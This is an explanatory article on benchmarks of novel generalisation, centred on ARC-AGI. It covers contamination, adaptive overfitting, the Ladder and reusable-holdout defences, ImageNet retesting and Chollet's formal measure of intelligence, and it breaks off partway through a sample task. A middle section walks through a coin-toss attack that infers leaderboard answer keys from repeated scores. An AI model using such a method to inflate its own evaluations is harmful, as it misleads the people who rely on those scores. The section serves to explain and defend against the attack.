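# Benchmarks of novel generalisation: ARC-AGI and the design of private, renewed and adversarial tests

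## What a test of generalisation measures, and how it goes wrong

In artificial intelligence, generalisation is a system's ability to handle cases it did not meet while learning. Most tests in the field measure some form of it. A smaller group aims to measure a more demanding form, the ability to solve problems of a kind the system has never practised. The best known of these tests is ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and which now has three generations. In the first two, a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, and has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the ARC competition, the puzzles assume only what their designers call core knowledge priors, which are basic notions such as objects, counting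 and simple geometry that children typically acquire before the age of four.

### Training data, held-out sets and benchmarks

A machine-learning system gets its abilities from training data, a large stock of examples that a training procedure uses to adjust the system's internal numbers, called weights. To test whether those abilities carry over to new examples, researchers keep some examples out of training and score the system on them. These examples are called the held-out set, or test set. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, defines the goal as measuring the expected loss on a random future example, where loss is a number for how wrong an answer is. Loss on the held-out set serves as an estimate of this. A benchmark is a contest based on this method, with fixed tasks, rules and scoring. *The emerging science of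 machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the recipe as "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

The method works as long as future cases resemble past ones. If a system trained on thousands of two-digit sums is tested on two-digit sums it has not seen, the items are new but of a familiar kind. If it is tested on a question about calendars instead, the kind is also new, and researchers call the test out-of-distribution.

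*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,600 new ARC-style puzzles, each with ten test grids. A very small network, with about 18 million parameters, was trained on three worked examples of every puzzle and got all ten test grids right on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 worked examples of each, the same design got all ten right on 58.3%, well ahead of every large language model in the study. The test grids were new to the network both times, so the higher score came from more practice on the same puzzles.

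A test can also be too far removed from the training tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for whether AI agents improve with experience at business tasks, notes that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, a gain may only reflect reuse of a template, and that if the two have nothing in common, a failure shows only that there was nothing to transfer. The benchmark spreads simple rules across the training tasks and recombines them in the test. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) sorts such distances into levels. The distance is hard to establish for today's language models, because they train on huge copies of the web and outside testers don't know what the training data contains.

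### One answer, several routes to it

Suppose someone writes the following puzzle, in which each digit stands for a colour and 0 for an empty cell.

```
First example           Second example          Test
0 4 0      0 4 0        0 0 0      0 0 0        0 0 6      ? ? ?
0 4 0  ->  0 4 0        5 0 0  ->  5 0 0        0 0 6  ->  ? ? ?
0 4 2      0 4 0        5 0 3      5 0 0        0 3 6      ? ? ?
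1 4 2      0 4 0        5 2 3      5 0 0        1 3 6      ? ? ?
```

The intended rule is to keep the tallest bar and delete the others, so the answer is a grid containing only the column of 6s. A system may recall that grid because the puzzle and its solution were in its training data. It may apply a routine learned from thousands of training puzzles in which the largest object survives. Or it may have seen nothing similar and work out the rule from the examples. Position cannot matter, because the surviving bar is in the middle in one example and at the left in the other. Touching the top edge cannot matter either, because the 5s stop short of it, but height fits both examples.

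ARC is meant to measure reasoning, but a grader who compares the grid with an answer key gives the same mark whether the system reasoned, recalled the answer or applied a routine. Routine and reasoning also differ only in degree (people bring plenty of practice to puzzles too), so a test-maker can only try to make recall and routine less useful.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its tasks, or close copies of them, reach the training data or the system looks them up during the test, which allows recall across the whole test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes into training data. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions also reproduce the problems. Question-and-answer collections for later rounds of training include similar items, and some developers add test items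 deliberately to climb a leaderboard. Deleting exact copies only partly helps, because a filter that looks for matching strings of words can miss reworded items. A survey, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), calls reworded items in the training data syntactic contamination and distinguishes this from exact contamination, where the same item appears in both the training and the test data.

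A little arithmetic gives the size of the effect. Let c be the share of test items that the system has memorised, and p its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right without having seen any of them. Suppose that it answers every memorised item correctly and does as well as ever on the rest. Then

score = c + (1 − c)p.

If 20% of the tasks are contaminated (c) and the system's true accuracy is 40% (p), the score is 20% + 80% × 40% = 52%. Contamination adds c(1 − p), here 12 points, so it raises the scores of weak systems most. With the same contamination, a system with a true accuracy of 90% would rise only to 92%. Contamination can also reverse a ranking, since an uncontaminated system with a true accuracy of 50% would rank below the weaker one at 52%. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares this to a worse student who crammed better for the exam.

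The equation could be solved for p if c were known, but c is hard to determine in practice. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which compares contamination measures across 13 benchmarks and seven models, describes even defining a contaminated item as surprisingly difficult. It also reports that larger models gain more from contamination than smaller ones where scores can still improve. The formula, which assumes that a model remembers an item either completely or not at all, can indicate how large the distortion might be but cannot be used to correct a published score.

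### Tuning to the test

A held-out set can lose its value even if no items leak. This can happen when a team scores its system, changes it, scores it again and keeps the version that did better. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a post published by Google, explains that once a team modifies its model because of a held-out score, the model and the held-out data are no longer independent. The leaderboard score can then keep rising while true performance stays the same. This is called overfitting, which means doing well on a test through features of it that do not carry over to new problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a slower version that involves a whole field. When many groups work for years to improve on one popular benchmark, their techniques come to suit that benchmark in particular.

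A program can score much higher on public tasks than on unpublished ones, as checks by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC tests, show. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public evaluation tasks and 17% on unpublished ones. The unpublished tasks were somewhat harder, so tuning to the public tasks may not explain the whole 22-point gap. But an entry by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% on the same public set and 43% on the unpublished one, so difficulty alone probably does not explain the gap either.

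Developers know what popular tests look like and choose training data accordingly. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this milder practice from cheating. No test items leak, but a comparison between two models then partly reflects how much each was trained on that kind of task. One remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test. This makes sense for ranking models on a familiar kind of task, but it would defeat the purpose of a test meant to pose unfamiliar problems.

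### Measuring something else

A benchmark is meant to measure something that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues treat it as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, such as grade-school word problems, marked by exact match, for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about the phenomenon. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review came with any argument for their construct validity. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score would therefore not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also require structured output such as JSON, and a model can get the answer right but lose the mark for formatting.

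The grid puzzle above has a flaw of this sort. In every grid the tallest bar also has the highest digit, so the rule "keep the highest digit" fits both examples and gives the right answer to the test. If a grid had a tall bar of 2s beside a short bar of 8s, a solver using that rule would wrongly keep the 8s.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 simple ARC-style tasks to three AI models and asked for the rule as well as the grid. When the grids came as text, OpenAI's o3 matched or slightly beat the human accuracy of 73%, but about 27% of its correct grids rested on a wrong rule or one the designers had not intended, against about 7% for people. On a task about removing the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by colour code, though the codes were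 arbitrary labels. The 7% figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. Newer models may also behave differently. Accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When the grids came as images, o3 (with Python tools) stated the intended rule for 40.0% of tasks but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

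Using more test grids per puzzle helps to expose an accidental rule. In the experiment by Mondorf and colleagues, the best large model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one of the ten grids right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten right on only 23%, so a single correct grid is weak evidence that a model has found the rule. Requiring all ten is harsh, though, because a solver that has the right rule but a 10% chance of slipping on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

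### How much a small test can tell

Luck adds an error of its own, and it is largest on small tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would have given another score. For tasks with a right-or-wrong mark, the typical size of the deviation, called the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

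where p is the accuracy and n the number of tasks. At p = 50%, a test of 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points, and a test of 55 pass-or-fail tasks one of 6.7 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so a score of 50% on 100 tasks is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The hidden sets of the first ARC generation had 100 tasks each.

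Comparisons between systems are even less certain. If two systems near 50% each take a separate test of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so a lead of less than 14 points could be due to chance. Miller recommends giving both systems the same tasks and analysing the differences task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both systems, so some of the chance variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference falls to 5 points.

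On small tests even these intervals are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. A system that gets 20 out of 20, for example, has a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain. They recommend the Wilson interval, which still works at these extremes (it gives about 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20), or a Bayesian equivalent. Writing more questions is expensive when the work needs experts. One set of 510 labelled legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed.

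An error bar accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled, so adding tasks would just narrow the interval around the contaminated 52%. For tests of unfamiliar problems, the idea of a pool of tasks is itself doubtful, because the interval describes other tasks that the same authors might have written, while the next new problem may come from a different source.

### Public, secret, renewed and adversarial tests

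Test-makers have several defences, each with a drawback. Anyone can read the tasks in a public test, so everybody can check the results, but the test has a short life. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that copies of a new benchmark quickly spread across the web. A semi-private test uses unpublished tasks that the testers send to model providers through their programming interfaces (APIs), so some tasks may leak. A private test runs only where the provider cannot see the tasks, which excludes commercial models that run solely on their owners' computers. A renewed test replaces or adds tasks on a schedule, so somebody has to keep writing them, and scores from different editions are hard to compare. An adversarial test keeps tasks because current models fail them, which tilts the test towards the weaknesses of the particular models used to select the tasks.

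These designs can be used together. ARC Prize scores leading commercial models on semi-private tasks and requires the providers to agree not to retain the data. It also releases a new version of ARC-AGI roughly once a year, because it expects the older tasks to leak a little over time.

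## Reusing one test set: theory and evidence, 2015–2019

A test-maker who keeps the answers secret but returns a score still reveals some information about them. On a test of 4,000 yes/no items, the answer key holds 4,000 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. A score can take only 4,001 values, so it reveals at most 12 bits about the key, but a team can accumulate information by submitting repeatedly. Adaptive overfitting is overfitting that occurs when each new submission depends on the scores of earlier ones. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers worked out how severe it could be, designed defences against it, and then checked how much it had harmed real benchmarks.

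### An attack that never reads the questions

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, published the test items, withheld the answers and returned a score for every answer sheet. The attacker ignores the items altogether. A slightly stronger version of the attack goes like this:

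1. Fill in k answer sheets by tossing coins, submit them and note the scores.
2. On every sheet that scored below half, flip all the answers, so that a score of 49% becomes 51%.
3. For each item, give the answer that most of the sheets now give.

With n items, the score of a coin-toss sheet typically misses 50% by 1/(2√n), which is 0.8 points for 4,000 items. After the flipping, the sheets beat 50% by about 0.4/√n on average, or 0.6 points. Each sheet is nearly worthless on its own. But the sheets err independently of one another, so in a majority vote most of the errors cancel out while the slight lean towards the right answer accumulates. If a right answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the k votes on an item add up to 0.8k/√n on average, with a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is therefore right with a probability of about

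Φ(0.8√(k/n)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For k = 1,000 and n = 4,000 this is Φ(0.4), or about 65%. Blum and Hardt discard the weak sheets instead of flipping them, which by the same reasoning gives about 61%. On any items outside the scored set, the vote is still right only half the time.

Small tests are much easier to attack. With 100 yes/no items, 100 submissions would be enough to score about 79%, whereas 1,000 submissions against 50,000 items would reach only about 54%. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, hardly helps, because on a test of n items the attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√n in each score (1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items). The answer format matters more. If each answer is a whole coloured grid, practically every random guess is wrong, and the attacker learns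 almost nothing from a series of zero scores.

Suppose instead that somebody writes all k sheets before seeing any score. By a standard inequality, the probability that any of the k scores misses the true accuracy by more than ε is then at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For 1,000 sheets and 4,000 items, all the scores are within 3.6 points of the truth with 95% probability. This margin grows only as √((log k)/n), so for a million sheets it would be 4.7 points. By contrast, the attacker's gain grows roughly as √(k/n) until it nears the maximum. *The Generic Holdout* expresses the same contrast as the number of questions that n data points can support. That number is exponential in n if the analyst fixes the questions in advance, but only proportional to n if the analyst naively adapts them.

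### The reusable holdout

An analyst can make the same mistake unintentionally while following what looks like good practice. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each, labelled each record by coin toss, and put half of the records in a holdout set. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept only those that showed the same correlation in the holdout half, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set because that set had helped select its attributes, although nothing can predict a coin toss better than 50% of the time.

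In *Science* the same year, Hardt and five co-authors presented a remedy, the reusable holdout. The analyst may do anything with the training set but can question the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If the question is how accurate a model is, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, for instance one point plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the figure holds up.
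3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members. It ensures that changing any single record barely changes the probability of any answer. The coin-toss attack combines the small effects that individual items have on the scores, and the noise limits how much an analyst can learn from those effects.

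The theorem by Dwork and colleagues limits the error to roughly B^(1/4)·√(log k/n) for k questions, a budget of B failed checks and n holdout items, leaving out constants and a small logarithmic factor. This limit grows with the number of questions about as slowly as if the analyst had fixed them all in advance, and most of the increase over that case comes from the failed checks. In the simulation, Thresholdout estimated the coin-toss classifier's accuracy to within the 4-point threshold that the researchers had set. When 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

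The theorem's large constants make it hard to apply in practice. Keeping 1,000 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence requires about 1.7 million holdout items, even with a budget of just one failed check. Dwork and colleagues' simulation worked with looser settings than the proof requires, but the guarantee doesn't cover those settings. Models that memorise their training data are also a problem. Their training accuracy is close to 100%, so the gap between training and holdout accuracy would exceed the threshold on nearly every question and use up the budget. The proof allows the first estimate to come from somewhere other than the training set, but the test-maker then needs another source of reasonable estimates.

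### The Ladder

A leaderboard only needs an accurate score for the best submission so far, and Blum and Hardt based their defence, the Ladder, on this. The algorithm stores a step size η and the lowest error rate it has published for a team. It computes each new submission's error rate on the hidden answers. If the new rate is lower than the stored rate by more than η, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, it repeats the stored rate.

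Suppose η is one percentage point and the published error rate is 30%. A submission with an error rate of 29.6% gets 30%. One with 28.7% improves on 30% by more than η, so the leaderboard changes to 29%. Another with 28.2% also gets 29%, because it is not below 28%. The coin-toss attacker, who needs to know which sheets did slightly better than half, now mostly receives the same number.

Blum and Hardt's proof relies on the limited information an attacker can get from the published scores. The published score can improve only about 1/η times, so there are relatively few possible score histories, and the attacker's next submission depends only on that history. Blum and Hardt list every submission that could follow from any history and apply the inequality for submissions fixed in advance to the whole list. Reducing η lengthens the list, but increasing it makes the published scores coarser.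 The best choice of η gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order √(log k/n), even for submissions fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between these two bounds with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4.

| Setting | Growth of the error, without constants | Extra items needed to halve the error |
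|---|---|---|
| Submissions fixed in advance | √(log k/n) | 4 times as many |
| Exact scores, adaptive attacker | √(k/n) | 4 times as many |
| Reusable holdout with budget B | B^(1/4)·√(log k/n) | about 4 times as many |
| Ladder | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | about 8 times as many |
| Randomised Ladder | 1/n^0.4 | about 5.7 times as many |

Earlier work had found that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions. The Ladder avoids this limit by leaving most submissions unscored. As a result, a team cannot tell whether its model got slightly better or much worse. A team with several accounts could also collect more information than intended, unless the organiser runs one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

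For k = 1,000 and n = 4,000, the Ladder's formula gives about 16 points, no better than what the coin-toss attack achieves. At that size, the evidence for the Ladder comes from simulation. Blum and Hardt attacked a version that sets its own margin from the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. They adapted the attack to suit the Ladder, and the published score still deviated no more than chance would explain for k random sheets. This version has no proof, and they call its significance test a heuristic.

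Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rerun a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions, and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. But the original competition had shown little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder does no harm in such a case, not that it would help where overfitting is severe. The order at the top of the ranking was mostly noise anyway, since only two of the nine submissions behind the leader differed from it significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

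A simpler defence is for organisers to decide the result on separate data. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on test items that were never used to calculate a reported accuracy. Kaggle already held back part of each test set for the final ranking and limited how often a team could submit, as organisers of today's secret tests also do.

### Rebuilding the image benchmarks

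All of this concerns the worst case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues examined the effect of years of reuse in practice. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), two collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers took the role of the students who had labelled the original images.

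Every model did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain only about one point of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues were left with two possible explanations: the field had tuned its models to the old test images, or the new images were harder.

A single model cannot settle this, but a series of models from different years can. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If tuning explained the drop, they should have lost more than the early ones, and part of the field's apparent progress should have vanished. Instead the new accuracy followed the old one along a straight line:

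CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so a gain of one point on the old test went with a gain of more than one point on the new one, and better models lost slightly less accuracy. The ranking barely changed. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early neural network, stayed in 64th place, and the former leader fell to third but had the same accuracy as the new leader to one decimal place.

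The researchers had direct evidence for the other explanation. When they gathered ImageNet candidates, they showed each image to at least ten online workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They then assembled three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled images. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the set with a mean selection frequency of 0.73, 3.2 points lower for the set with 0.85, and 2.1 points higher for the set with 0.93. The choice of which images to include, which most people would regard as a detail of data cleaning, therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, more than the gap between almost any two modern models in the study.

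The original ImageNet images, however, had a selection frequency of 0.71 by the same measure, so the set with 0.73 should have been no harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a bias to measurement error in the selection frequencies. In a simplified case, 90% of people would select each clear image and 50% would select each doubtful one. In an unfiltered pool with equal numbers of each kind, about 67% of the images that get exactly seven votes from ten workers are doubtful. In a set already filtered to nine clear images for every doubtful one, only about 18% are. Matching the two sets on measured votes would therefore make the new test's images less clear, on average, than the old ones.

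Even a small bias of this sort would matter, because accuracy changed by about 0.7 points for each hundredth of selection frequency between the sets at 0.73 and 0.85. An error of 0.05 might therefore account for three or four points of the drop. The critique weakens the claim that image models fail on new pictures of the same difficulty. It gives no new reason to suspect tuning, because it attributes more of the drop to the images themselves.

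The experiment could not detect overfitting if years of reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the ranking and the slope would look just as they do. Recht and colleagues point this out, and note that ruling out such overfitting would probably take a second test set from exactly the same source as the first.

### A hundred competitions

Kaggle had been producing such pairs of test sets for years. Each competition used one part of its hidden data to score submissions on the public leaderboard, which participants consulted throughout, and another part only once, for the final ranking. When the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, so a systematic gap between a team's two scores is a sign of adaptive overfitting. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions and found little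 evidence of substantial overfitting.

These competitions cover more kinds of data and model than the two image benchmarks. But their participants could submit only a limited number of times, and they had good reason not to overfit to the public score because they knew it would not decide who won. A company that advertises its position on a public leaderboard lacks that incentive.

### Why reuse did little harm

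The coin-toss attacker's answer sheets contain no knowledge of the subject, so any accuracy above 50% in the final vote comes from the leaderboard scores. An ordinary researcher submits a model that has learned from thousands of training examples, and needs the test mainly to confirm that it works. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may in effect run the Ladder themselves. If a team pays attention to a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, it ignores the small fluctuations that the attack exploits.

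Recht and colleagues add that researchers tested only a narrow range of models, because they trained similar networks by similar methods on the same training set. Many of these models made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10. When models differ so little, selecting the one with the best test score introduces little bias. The experiments do not show which of the two explanations matters more, and both may be partly right.

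Neither argument carries over to a language model trained on the open web, because both concern how much a developer can learn from scores. In the example of 4,000 yes/no items, each submission reveals at most 12 bits, but a web page with the answer key supplies all 4,000 at once, and restricting scores cannot prevent that. The argument about similar models also assumes a fixed training set, which image researchers shared and kept separate from the test by convention. Developers of language models each collect their own data, and the test may be in it. The stable rankings of 2019 are therefore good evidence that honest model selection is less dangerous than the theory allows, but they don't show whether a model has memorised test items. To find that out, researchers later had to rewrite language-model tests and compare the scores.

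Semi-private tests also risk leaking the questions themselves through the provider. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should treat a test of generative AI as leaked from the moment anyone shares it online or sends it over a network.

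## "On the Measure of Intelligence" and the first ARC tasks, 2019

The Ladder and the reusable holdout are ways to keep scores accurate on a fixed task, such as naming the object in a photograph. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) that even an accurate score on a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence.

### How developers buy skill

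A score measures skill, which developers can produce by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by supplying so much training data that most test cases resemble training examples. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public gaining access to it, people well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

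Skill is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have used some more general ability to learn it. A chess program may have no such ability, because its developers can do much of the work of learning the game for it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. If two programs with the same initial knowledge reach the same level at chess, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician Yuri Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that efficiency as one manifestation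 of intelligence.

### Levels of generalisation

Chollet ranks systems by how unfamiliar a case they can handle.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its makers worked out in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that goes through every position |
| Local, or robustness | New cases of a familiar kind within a known task | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
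| Broad, or flexibility | Situations its makers did not foresee, within a broad category of tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues retested needed only local generalisation, because the new photographs showed the same classes of object as the old ones. Chollet regards even human intelligence as specialised, and he limits his measure to the range of tasks that people can handle rather than all possible tasks.

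Generalisation also depends on who has met a case before. Suppose a developer studies hundreds of grid puzzles, notices that many involve completing a symmetrical pattern, and writes a program to do this. The program then solves a symmetry puzzle it has never processed. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation, because the puzzle is new to the system. But the developer already knew this type of puzzle and had worked out how to solve it. Developer-aware generalisation requires the case to be new to both the system and its developer.

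An ordinary held-out set tests only system-centric generalisation, because developers know what sort of item it contains. To test developer-aware generalisation, a test-maker has to hide the tasks from people as well as programs, and the hidden tasks have to differ in kind from the published ones.

### The formula

Chollet also states his definition mathematically. In a training phase, a learning system responds to a series of situations and receives feedback. It produces a skill program, and only this program is evaluated. The program's score measures skill, whereas intelligence is a property of the process that produced the program.

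The mathematics comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros contain little information because a one-line program can print them, whereas a record of a million coin tosses usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that produces s given r as input, so it is small if r contains most of the information in s.

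In slightly simplified notation, let θ be the score that counts as success on a task, S the shortest program that reaches θ in the evaluation, and R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. Generalisation difficulty is then

GD = H(S | R) / H(S),

or the share of the information in S that R does not supply. (Chollet's prose describes it as the share that the training solution explains, which is the opposite of what his formula gives.)

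In the puzzle with the coloured bars, the accidental rule, "keep the highest digit", might take less code than the intended one. R would then be the program for the highest digit. On a test grid where the digit rule fails, S would be the program for the tallest bar. If S is 200 bits long and turning R into S takes 60 bits, GD is 60/200, or 0.3. If R already solves the test, GD is practically zero and the task needs no generalisation.

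Priors, P, are the share of S that the system has before training. With L₀ for the system in its initial state,

P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S).

A developer who builds the solution into the system brings P close to 1.

Experience, E, is the relevant information that the system receives during training. At step t the system is in state Lₜ and receives data dₜ, so that

E = Σₜ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] / H(S).

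Each term is the number of bits by which the new data brings the system closer to S. Data with no new relevant information adds nothing to E, but information that a system forgets and has to receive again counts twice.

The intelligence of the system, over a chosen range of tasks, is the average over those tasks of

ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E).

A curriculum C is one possible series of training situations, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula from which the system learns enough to reach θ, and GD and E can differ between curricula. The weight ω is the value somebody places on skill at the task.

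For example, a test might have a single task with one possible curriculum, ω and θ both set to 1, and a GD of 0.6. A system that starts with no relevant knowledge and receives exactly the information it needs has P = 0 and E = 1, and scores 0.6. A forgetful system that needs to receive all of that information three times has E = 3 and scores 0.2. If the developers extend the curriculum until it contains nearly every test situation, GD might drop to 0.05, and the efficient system would then score only 0.05 even with a perfect result.

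An older definition, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), has no such denominator. It adds up the rewards an agent earns across all computable environments, with more weight on environments that a short program can describe. By that definition, two agents that earn the same rewards are equally intelligent, even if one has far more built-in knowledge.

### Why nobody can calculate it

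No general procedure can calculate H. To find the shortest program for s, one would have to try programs in order of length until one of them printed s. Some of these programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which of them will ever stop. The length of any program known to print s is an upper limit on H(s), but lower limits mostly can't be proved. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explains, a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that no formal system can prove that an object's complexity exceeds a certain level. Upper limits alone don't help with GD, because it is a fraction and could be almost anything between 0 and 1 even if its numerator and denominator both have known upper limits.

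H also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts H by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long programs, but the rule of a grid puzzle is short and the shift could be larger than the whole rule. Gurevich raises this objection and the problem of computability in *On a measure of intelligence*, and treats the theory as a motivation rather than a foundation. P also has a practical problem, because L₀ for a human test-taker would be a complete description of a brain.

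One solution is to use a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does this for sequence puzzles, using Leonid Levin's measure, which depends on both program length and running time. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the C-Test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far led to a usable test.

Chollet instead tried to control the quantities through the design of the test. ARC tasks require only basic notions, so P should be about the same for everyone. Each task offers only a few examples, which limits E. Each also has its own rule, and the final test tasks are hidden, which should keep GD high. *PotARCin* (2026), a later study of ARC solvers, treats the demonstrations as the experience and the rule inferred from them as the skill. The score is the share of tasks solved.

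This score has no denominator either, so it lacks the penalty that the formula would impose for practice on a million similar puzzles. The designers can control what a task supplies but not what a test-taker brings to it, so they rely heavily on the hidden tasks being new. Much later, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) included one form of efficiency in its score by counting actions.

### The first 1,000 tasks

A grid in the 2019 collection can have any size from 1×1 to 30×30, and each cell has one of ten colours, which the files store as digits. According to *MADIL* (2025), a paper on a program for solving ARC, a task has 3.3 demonstration pairs on average. Most tasks have one test input. The solver has to choose the height and width of the output as well as the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. If a task has several test inputs, all the answers have to be right. Chollet allowed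 three attempts per test input and told the solver only whether each attempt was correct.

Not all later researchers followed these rules. *CodeIt* (2024) describes two conventions. One allows three attempts at each of the 400 public evaluation tasks, and the other allows one attempt at each of 412 tasks, made by splitting tasks that have several test inputs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, gives two attempts as the rule. Scores obtained under different conventions are not directly comparable.

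The collection has three parts. The 400 public training tasks are comparatively easy and introduce the format and the core knowledge. The evaluation set has another 400 public tasks, which are harder and let developers check their programs. *MADIL* adds that developers should look only at the training tasks, but nobody can enforce this. The other 200 tasks are hidden. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the organisers use 100 as a private set and 100 as a semi-private set for commercial models.

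The core knowledge priors come from developmental psychology, especially the work of Elizabeth Spelke. Chollet lists four groups:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another by contact.
- Agents pursue goals. In one task, for example, a line turns at obstacles and takes an efficient route to a target.
- Small numbers allow counting, comparing and simple sums.
- Basic geometry and topology cover lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside.

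The tasks need no language and no facts about the world.

### A task from the training set

The task with the file name 007bbfb7 has five demonstration pairs. This is one of them, with 0 for black and gaps added to make the output easier to read:

```
Input        Output
4 0 4        4 0 4   0 0 0   4 0 4
0 0 0        0 0 0   0 0 0   0 0 0
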